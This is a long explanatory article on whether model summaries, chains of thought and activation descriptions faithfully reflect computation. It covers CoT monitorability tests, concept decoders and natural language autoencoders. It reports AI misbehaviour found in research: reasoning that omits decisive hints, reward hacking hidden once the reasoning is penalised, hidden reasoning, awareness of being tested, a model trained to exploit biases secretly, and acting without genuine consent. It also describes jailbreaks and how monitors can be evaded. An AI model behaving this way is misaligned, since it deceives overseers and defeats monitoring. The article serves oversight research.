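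One invented student could add, subtract and multiply but not divide. The student also forgot to carry when adding, made mistakes with negative numbers, and failed whenever a 6 was involved. A standard model scored the student 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The written summary listed trouble with division, negative results, and multiplying by 6 or 7. It omitted the carrying errors and wrongly included the 7, but it was still more useful to a teacher than the four scores.

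The encoder can learn from the decoder's success. It writes several summaries of the same student, and each earns a reward based on how many answers the decoder then predicts correctly. The reward can also include a penalty for length. Training makes a summary more or less likely according to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If four summaries lead to accuracies of 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%, they get −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

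This brings back the incentive that produced the comma code, since the encoder is rewarded for anything that helps the decoder. Two features of the design make a code less likely. The decoder was frozen in the main training experiment, so it couldn't learn a private meaning for odd wording. The reward also depended on 20 questions that the encoder had not seen, so the encoder couldn't simply pass on the answers.

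Berthon and van der Schaar tested the approach on 2,000 simulated arithmetic students and on two real teaching datasets, including Eedi. The table shows the share of answers predicted correctly when a model saw a student's past answers directly and when it saw only a summary of them. The same model wrote and read the summary.

| Model | Simulated: direct | Simulated: summary | Eedi: direct | Eedi: summary |
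|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Across seven models and these two datasets, using the summary lowered performance by no more than two percentage points in 9 of 14 comparisons. It greatly improved Gemma's performance on the simulated students. The researchers had told all models to answer without reasoning first, so writing the summary may have been Gemma's only chance to look for patterns.

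On Eedi, GPT-5 with its summaries scored about 0.68, which a program could match by always predicting "correct", since students in that dataset answered 68% of questions correctly on average. A better version kept GPT-5 as the encoder and trained a smaller model as the decoder. It ranked first among the methods compared on Eedi at distinguishing questions students would get right from those they would get wrong, which a constant guess can't do.

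Most of the difficulty lies in writing the summary. GPT-4o predicted 98% of the answers when given a true description of each simulated student, compared with 80% from summaries it had written itself. With training on 800 simulated students, an encoder's predictions became better than GPT-4o's, and its summaries came to describe the students' skills more accurately. But it got no better at detecting misconceptions, and describing these is the main advantage of a written summary over a list of scores. Mentioning a misconception that affects only a few questions adds little to the reward, so an encoder can predict well without doing so.

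## Whether a model's written reasoning is a bottleneck

In the study of students, the decoder saw only the summary, but most language models that write before they answer can use more than what they wrote. They write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. At first, people got these steps by asking for them in the prompt. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, this improved the answers and moved more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

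Suppose the bank gives its loan applications to such a model. It writes "She missed a payment in March, and her debts are high for her income", and then "refuse". This looks like the predictor that answered three questions before deciding. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each from everything that came before:

zₜ = g(x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), and then y = f(x, z₁, …, z_T).

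The application, x, is still in front of the model when it produces the decision, y, so the model has a side channel.

### Why long calculations have to pass through the text

There is still a reason to expect the text to matter. Most language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and earlier ones, so information moves up the stack and forward along the text, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in.

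If each layer of a 40-layer network can do one step of a task, and the task has 100 steps that each need the result of the one before, the model can't complete the task without writing. It can do 40 steps, write down the result, do another 40, write down that result, and then do the last 20. For this task, the chain of thought is a bottleneck for the intermediate results but not for the question, which the model can reread at any point.

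Only two of the 99 intermediate results have to appear in the text, and they don't have to be in a form that people would understand. A token can carry a result in a private code, as the comma did in the beer reviews. A task of 40 steps or fewer needs no writing at all, so even if the model produces three paragraphs of reasoning for it, the answer need not depend on them.

Developers can also change how much fits into one pass. A looped Transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Three rounds of 40 layers would fit the 100 steps, so the model could skip writing them out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used loops in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, and that this alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned in steps nobody could read.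 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

### Cutting the reasoning short and planting hints

The direct way to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is to change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short and made the model answer from what was left, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The answer seldom changed on some multiple-choice science questions but often changed on algebra word problems. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written steps, as the layer argument predicts, because a more capable network can do more in one pass. The models in that study are now outdated and lacked the reasoning training that developers give current models.

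Another kind of test adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

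These low figures show that a chain of thought can omit something that decided the answer, but not that the text generally has no effect on it. Copying a hinted answer takes very little computation, so the layer argument gives no reason to expect the hint to appear in the text.

Later work turned such tests into a score. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, has a second model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and judge what the first model did. The score is

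(share of true cases that the monitor detects) × (share of other cases that it correctly clears).

A monitor that detects 80% of the cases where a hint mattered and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. This score measures monitorability, which is a weaker property than faithfulness because a monitor can infer what happened from a chain of thought that didn't cause it.

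Hint tests have a statistical problem too. Suppose a model picks option B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 36 of 100 runs with it. About 30 of those 36 answers would have been B anyway, so a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be accurate. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test sets with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by this kind of noise.

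### What the tests found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the suite on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Besides hints, the suite includes problems with few possible solution paths, where the monitor has to name the steps the model took. In other tasks, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test. The monitor sees the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything.

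Astra's chains of thought were less informative to the monitor than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap mostly closed for the longer ones. In two sets of tasks, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol at greater lengths, but OpenAI does not regard this as a real improvement. In one set, about asking for the user's consent, most of the monitor's misses came from flaws in the test, such as the monitor and the grader disagreeing about which file operation had required consent.

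Astra was still behind Sol at greater lengths on two other sets. One contained health questions to which OpenAI had added a patient's opinion, and the other concerned destructive actions. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning rationalised them with grounds that looked independent of the change. On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed information that was in the answer.

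The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, produced the result that matters most for the layer argument. It measured how hard a competition maths problem a model could solve without written reasoning. It expressed this as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. Sol's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Even if Astra's true horizon were half as long, it could solve, without written reasoning, many problems that Sol could solve only by writing.

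OpenAI also tested whether a model can hide long reasoning, using maths problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. It told the model to work on them unnoticed during an unrelated programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read everything detected the maths every time. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could normally solve. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning in innocent-looking text. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier than it would be in practice. Still, the test is good evidence that current models leave readable traces when they work on hard problems, which the layer argument alone could not establish.

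### Reasoning text that follows instructions

If a model can write whatever someone asks for in its chain of thought and still answer correctly, the text may have little to do with the answer. OpenAI studied this ability in March 2026 by giving 13 reasoning models problems along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The models struggled to control their chains of thought. They complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

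That finding was out of date six months later. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. AISI ran its own version and got 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. In both tests, control got harder as the text got longer.

The score combines the ability to control how reasoning is written with the ability to answer without using the written reasoning. In one example, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It did so, and the text contains the whole calculation, so this case gives no reason to think that the answer bypassed the reasoning. In another, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The text plainly contributed nothing to that answer, which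 is unsurprising because the question only requires remembering a name. A high score is therefore a warning about what models could do with their text, but weaker evidence about how much their answers normally depend on it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with Astra, states that the model's monitorability has decreased and that it can sometimes escape detection when testers instruct it to. It adds that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model that breaks restrictions less often can still be harder to catch when it does, and the evidence for the lower rate depends partly on being able to monitor the model.

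### What happens when training rewards the reasoning

The problem with training models to write honest-looking reasoning is that a grader can score only how the reasoning looks. Suppose a model can pass a programming test either by solving the task properly, which works 60% of the time, or by using a shortcut that breaks the rules, which the automated grader doesn't notice. The developer then adds a penalty of 1 whenever the chain of thought mentions the shortcut.

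| Behaviour | Average score without penalty | Average score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |
| Solves the task properly | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, training favours the second row. The shortcut remains, but the developer loses the text that revealed it. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

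Without the penalty, the first two rows score the same, so training gives the model no reason to leave the shortcut out of its written reasoning. Training also doesn't discourage the model from using the shortcut, so the developer has to find it, perhaps by reading the reasoning, and then fix the test or the grader.

This is the case for hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include hiding step-by-step reasoning from the graders. They also recommend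 penalising models that exploit their tests. In the example, that would mean lowering the score for the shortcut whether or not the model mentions it.

Companies have found the rule hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three of Anthropic's models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI made a similar mistake with several released models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

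Keeping graders away from the written reasoning may not be enough. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits learned for one can spread to the other. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the reasoning, yet Astra's control over its text rose during reinforcement learning. The company is also quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the rise, and it was still looking for the cause when it released the model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) later found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Models that are better at predicting text to begin with, and models with certain changes to their architecture, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers can hardly avoid improving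 text prediction, because it is close to what they mean by a better model.

Not everyone thinks developers should leave the reasoning untrained. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in an issue brief that process supervision, which scores the steps as well as the result, might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training with a reward that doesn't use a monitor. It favours chains of thought with high mutual information with the model's own output, I(z; y), so that readers can learn more from the text about what the model will produce. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not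 become less monitorable.

Mutual information alone would reward a private code as much as a plain statement. Monitors made better predictions here, which is evidence against a private code. But the objective measures how much the text reveals about the output, so a model could score well by deciding the answer in one pass and then stating it in the text. Bakker and Anwar do report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what a bottleneck would require.

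### A window or a rationalisation

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one, and recommends using it alongside other methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. For example, in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often asked for permission to do something, and sometimes went ahead although it had received only automated replies. In some of these cases, it had identified the replies as automated in its chain of thought. A log of its actions would not have shown whether it had recognized this or had mistaken the replies for a person's consent.

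But AISI also found that Astra often wrote about whether the exercise was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced what Astra did. Most monitoring today involves only reading the model's reasoning. To measure the influence, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changed, as in the early truncation tests.

People outside the company may not get to read the reasoning. AISI received summaries through OpenAI's public interface, and up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A summary is a separate account of the chain of thought, so it adds the weaknesses of any post-hoc explanation to those of the original text. The original is also becoming harder to follow because Astra writes in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, although AISI could generally understand it.

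The best evidence that a model's written reasoning is a rationalisation comes from tasks involving hints and remembered facts, where the model needs no written steps. The view that the text shows the model's actual reasoning is best supported by problems that take thousands of tokens. Both views can be right about their own cases, and the practical dispute is about how many dangerous tasks require written steps. Planning a long and complicated project probably still does. Deliberately giving a wrong answer on a test may not, and it is also among the hardest behaviours to detect from actions alone.

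Models have been getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect this to continue as models become more intelligent, although they call their two measures imperfect proxies. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very likely be unable to do its present job. That forecast relies heavily on one large jump between two models, and OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the change.

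OpenAI still relies on monitoring, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks of monitorability during training and before deployment. The company has said that it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave as intended, but the system card gives no figure for that limit. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring a model's activations, where the computation takes place whether or not the model writes anything down.

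## Forcing a description of a model's activations to be informative

Monitoring a model's activations is difficult because nobody knows the right description of an activation, so researchers can't train a network on correct descriptions the way they can train one on labelled x-rays.

In two recent systems, one network describes a model's activations, and a second network tests the description by predicting or rebuilding something from it alone. Like LIME and SHAP, these systems explain a model that already exists, but their training penalises descriptions that leave out information the second network needs.

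### Answering questions from a short list of concepts

The research organisation Transluce built a system of this kind, which Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. It explains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. For each token that Llama reads, an encoder takes the activations a from one layer and computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ contains 32,768 directions, one for each concept, and W₁a + b gives each concept a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. W₂ converts the result into a′, which a decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights. It receives a′ and a question in English, such as whether the assistant is using a shortcut, and writes a reply.

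The encoder produces its list without access to the question, so the list has to be useful for many questions. The decoder's only information about the activations comes from this list.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses the activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. This stage needs no labels because the text itself contains the right answers. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

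Nobody chooses the concepts, so after training a language model names each one from the passages that activate it most. Another model then uses the name to predict where the concept will be active in new text, and the concept's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Some names are still hard to use. When Llama assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The list is also long, since a 100-token message produces 1,600 entries. Each entry is a graded score, so it can leak information as the wing-bar scores did.

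In a training run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active. Huang and colleagues added a training term that moves inactive concepts towards the current activations, which kept over 90% of them in use. With this term, the names became more accurate as training data increased, but the gains levelled off past about 100 million tokens. With little data, the concepts scored better than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text, but with more data, autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them. The researchers suspect that predicting text may be too easy a task to keep improving the concepts.

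### What the decoder found in Llama

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak to request help with 50 harmful actions, then asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while the other methods, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck and giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled its success rate, because the list had left out information that the activations contained.

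In another test, the researchers asked Llama for very large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, which it could not produce unaided, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. But it did best with the bottleneck removed, and the version limited to 16 concepts began to succeed only with 72 million tokens of training. Because the hint was in the user's message, a decoder could also pass the test by recovering that message, without detecting how Llama reached its answer.

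The test with implanted concepts avoids this problem. The researchers gave Llama the message "Hi.", which didn't hint at any concept, and changed its activations by adding numbers that represented one of 58 concepts, such as oceans. The decoder named the concept much more often than Llama did, and more often than LatentQA, a similar decoder trained to read activations without a list in between. With enough training, the 16-concept version matched the version without a bottleneck. For a person reading the lists directly, though, a sparse autoencoder provided more relevant concepts.

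The list can also help people check a surprising answer. Llama usually refuses harmful requests by citing the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a name that included legal contexts. That name also included full stops and references to future events, so this is weak support for the decoder's answer. It would help to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests.

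A second case is more convincing. When Llama claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and date concepts were active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### From an activation to text and back

Anthropic's system uses ordinary text instead of a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed version is a few short paragraphs.

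An NLA consists of two networks that start as copies of the target model, the model that researchers want to explain. The verbalizer takes one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers that should match h. Training minimises the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where ‖h − R(z)‖² adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

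FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.5, and that the reconstructor's average error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text cut off at random points and ask what a language model would be "thinking" there. For a history text that stops at "Annals of the Jos", Opus writes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The researchers then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the same points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE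 of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then improves both networks. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors, much as it favoured the student summaries that produced good predictions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. A penalty stops the verbalizer from straying too far from how it wrote before. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

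NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What a good reconstruction establishes

The target model and the NLA compute different things:

target model: x → h → y

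NLA: h → z → R(z).

The description z is a bottleneck for the reconstruction, so if the reconstruction is good, z must contain information about h. But the target model computes its answer y from h and its other activations, not from z, so deleting the NLA would not change any answer.

An FVE of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a small part of an activation may determine an answer. Since the NLA reads one token at one layer, it can also miss information that reaches the answer through other tokens or layers.

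The loss doesn't require the description to have its ordinary meaning either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start in early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. The final descriptions are therefore readable because of the summaries Opus wrote and the penalty for drifting, not because of the reconstruction test.

Even a readable description may be more about the text the model has just read than about what the model is doing with it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on the small open model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations of 12 tokens. A verbalizer could therefore score well mostly by quoting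 the text. The 12-token NLA's verbalizer copied 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

Denamganaï (2026) describes two related findings in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Anurin found that a description written for one model remained useful to another model's reconstructor, as one would expect if it mainly summarised the input. Zhang and Turner changed only the warm start, so that one NLA began with implausible descriptions. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard version's. If the judge was roughly right, descriptions that differ greatly in plausibility can reconstruct activations almost equally well.

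### Looking for a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, as the selector and predictor did in the beer reviews, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points, and translating them into French, all of which should preserve their meaning. If the information were in particular word choices, the reconstructor would do much worse on the altered text. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

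Two other changes, compressing the description to two or three sentences and removing contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially. Both delete information that a reader could have seen, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

Denamganaï independently tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test measured how far changing the text moved the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction for another conversation. A typical paraphrase moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Shuffled words also lose much of their meaning for people, so the second figure is weak evidence about whether the text contains a code. However, about one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

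These tests can detect a code that depends on wording, but they miss one carried by the claims themselves. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a text mentions a certain Korean king whenever the text concerns Korean history, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn that this claim indicates Korean history, and translating the description into French would preserve the claim.

### False claims that help the reconstruction

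NLA descriptions do contain false claims of this sort. For example, one description falsely stated that a text about Korean historical records referred to a specific chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations and found that they occurred at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations.

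The researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Training can therefore reward a false claim if it helps the reconstructor approximate the original activations.

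Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor matched an activation better from its original description than from a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave the better match in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. It gave a better match than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The table shows how much each kind of replacement text increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle.

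| Replacement for the original description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| Same description with one claim changed | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Description from another conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in new words lowered the reconstruction score more than a false one in nearly the same words. The score would therefore be little help to a reader who wants to know whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

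The experiment is small. The main comparison has 35 conversations, and the 95% interval for the 60.2% runs from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If "trademark" was a confabulation, replacing it would not make the description worse, which would push the result towards chance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA output for its themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true, but they could check this only for claims about the input text. Claims about the model's plans or suspicions can't be checked against the text, so they tested some of those by experiment.

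### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA description already mentioned a rabbit several times. To test whether this was a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

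Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then scaled Δ, added it to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model continue. Using the difference cancels any errors the two reconstructions share. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

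Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A further experiment guards against this. Opus was told to give a random odd number, but a note in its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting edit. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit, although the edited description did not tell it to. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public interface.

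They also tried replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This is closer to a real bottleneck, because the model has to continue from what the text preserves at that point. On Opus 4.6, the rhyme did not change. On the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the rhyme consistently changed to "mouse". Whether a description is good enough to carry a plan may therefore depend on the model and the layer.

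### Suspicions that a model does not write down

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised 16 evaluations as tests. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware in that response if the NLA description for any of those tokens referred to a test.

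By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. The model never wrote that it suspected a test on 7 of those 10. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers then varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within noise. They also pushed the model towards or away from representing a test by adding numbers to its activations, and the measured awareness moved in the expected direction.

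The percentages mean little. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as aware, because each response has 50 descriptions and one mention is enough. The method can also miss awareness. In an evaluation where the model can blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

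The suspicion may also come from the verbalizer. It is a copy of a capable model, so it may recognise an exam question from the activation and add "this is a test" itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation encodes, but argue that it has less opportunity to do so than a model that reads the whole transcript, since it receives only one activation.

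### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

For an earlier study, researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to be misaligned. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

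Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for the cause of Haiku's behaviour. Sonnet could question Haiku and use various tools. An audit succeeded if it established that Haiku knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Audits with an NLA could succeed without access to any training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, Sonnet asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. An NLA also raised the success rate when Sonnet could search the data from every stage of Haiku's training. When Sonnet could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

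The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and it might have named the study from that knowledge rather than from the activation. However, NLAs for a later layer of Haiku did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered. An auditor would learn the secret either way, but only reading it from the activation would show that the NLA works as intended.

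NLAs have also produced leads in real audits. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian came up in NLA descriptions well before the answer began, and even before the mention of vodka in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Because they could check the data directly, the finding did not depend on trusting the NLA.

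### Predicting what a change would do

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model would do if the input were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* In one example, a program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

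They collected many such cases, along with edits that made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The team included several of the researchers who developed NLAs, so hostility to the method probably doesn't explain the negative result.

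The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits how NLAs are trained, because listing what an activation contains is enough to rebuild it. The descriptions were also compared with a strong reader of the transcript, which may leave little for any tool to add.

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where the descriptions helped. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a piece of prose, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so such descriptions are probably most useful when no more capable model is available.

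Training an NLA for longer did not always make it more useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a text and the methods Qwen used for maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Training can remove information that would help an auditor if that information contributes too little to the reconstruction.

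They therefore tried rewarding accuracy directly. For a final 50 rounds, Opus 4.8 compared each description with the original text and with possible continuations, and training rewarded correct claims as well as good reconstruction. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and most other scores did not get much worse. When they used such a reward from the start, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors. The reward also did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because Opus had nothing to check them against.

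## Learning one readable text from all the data

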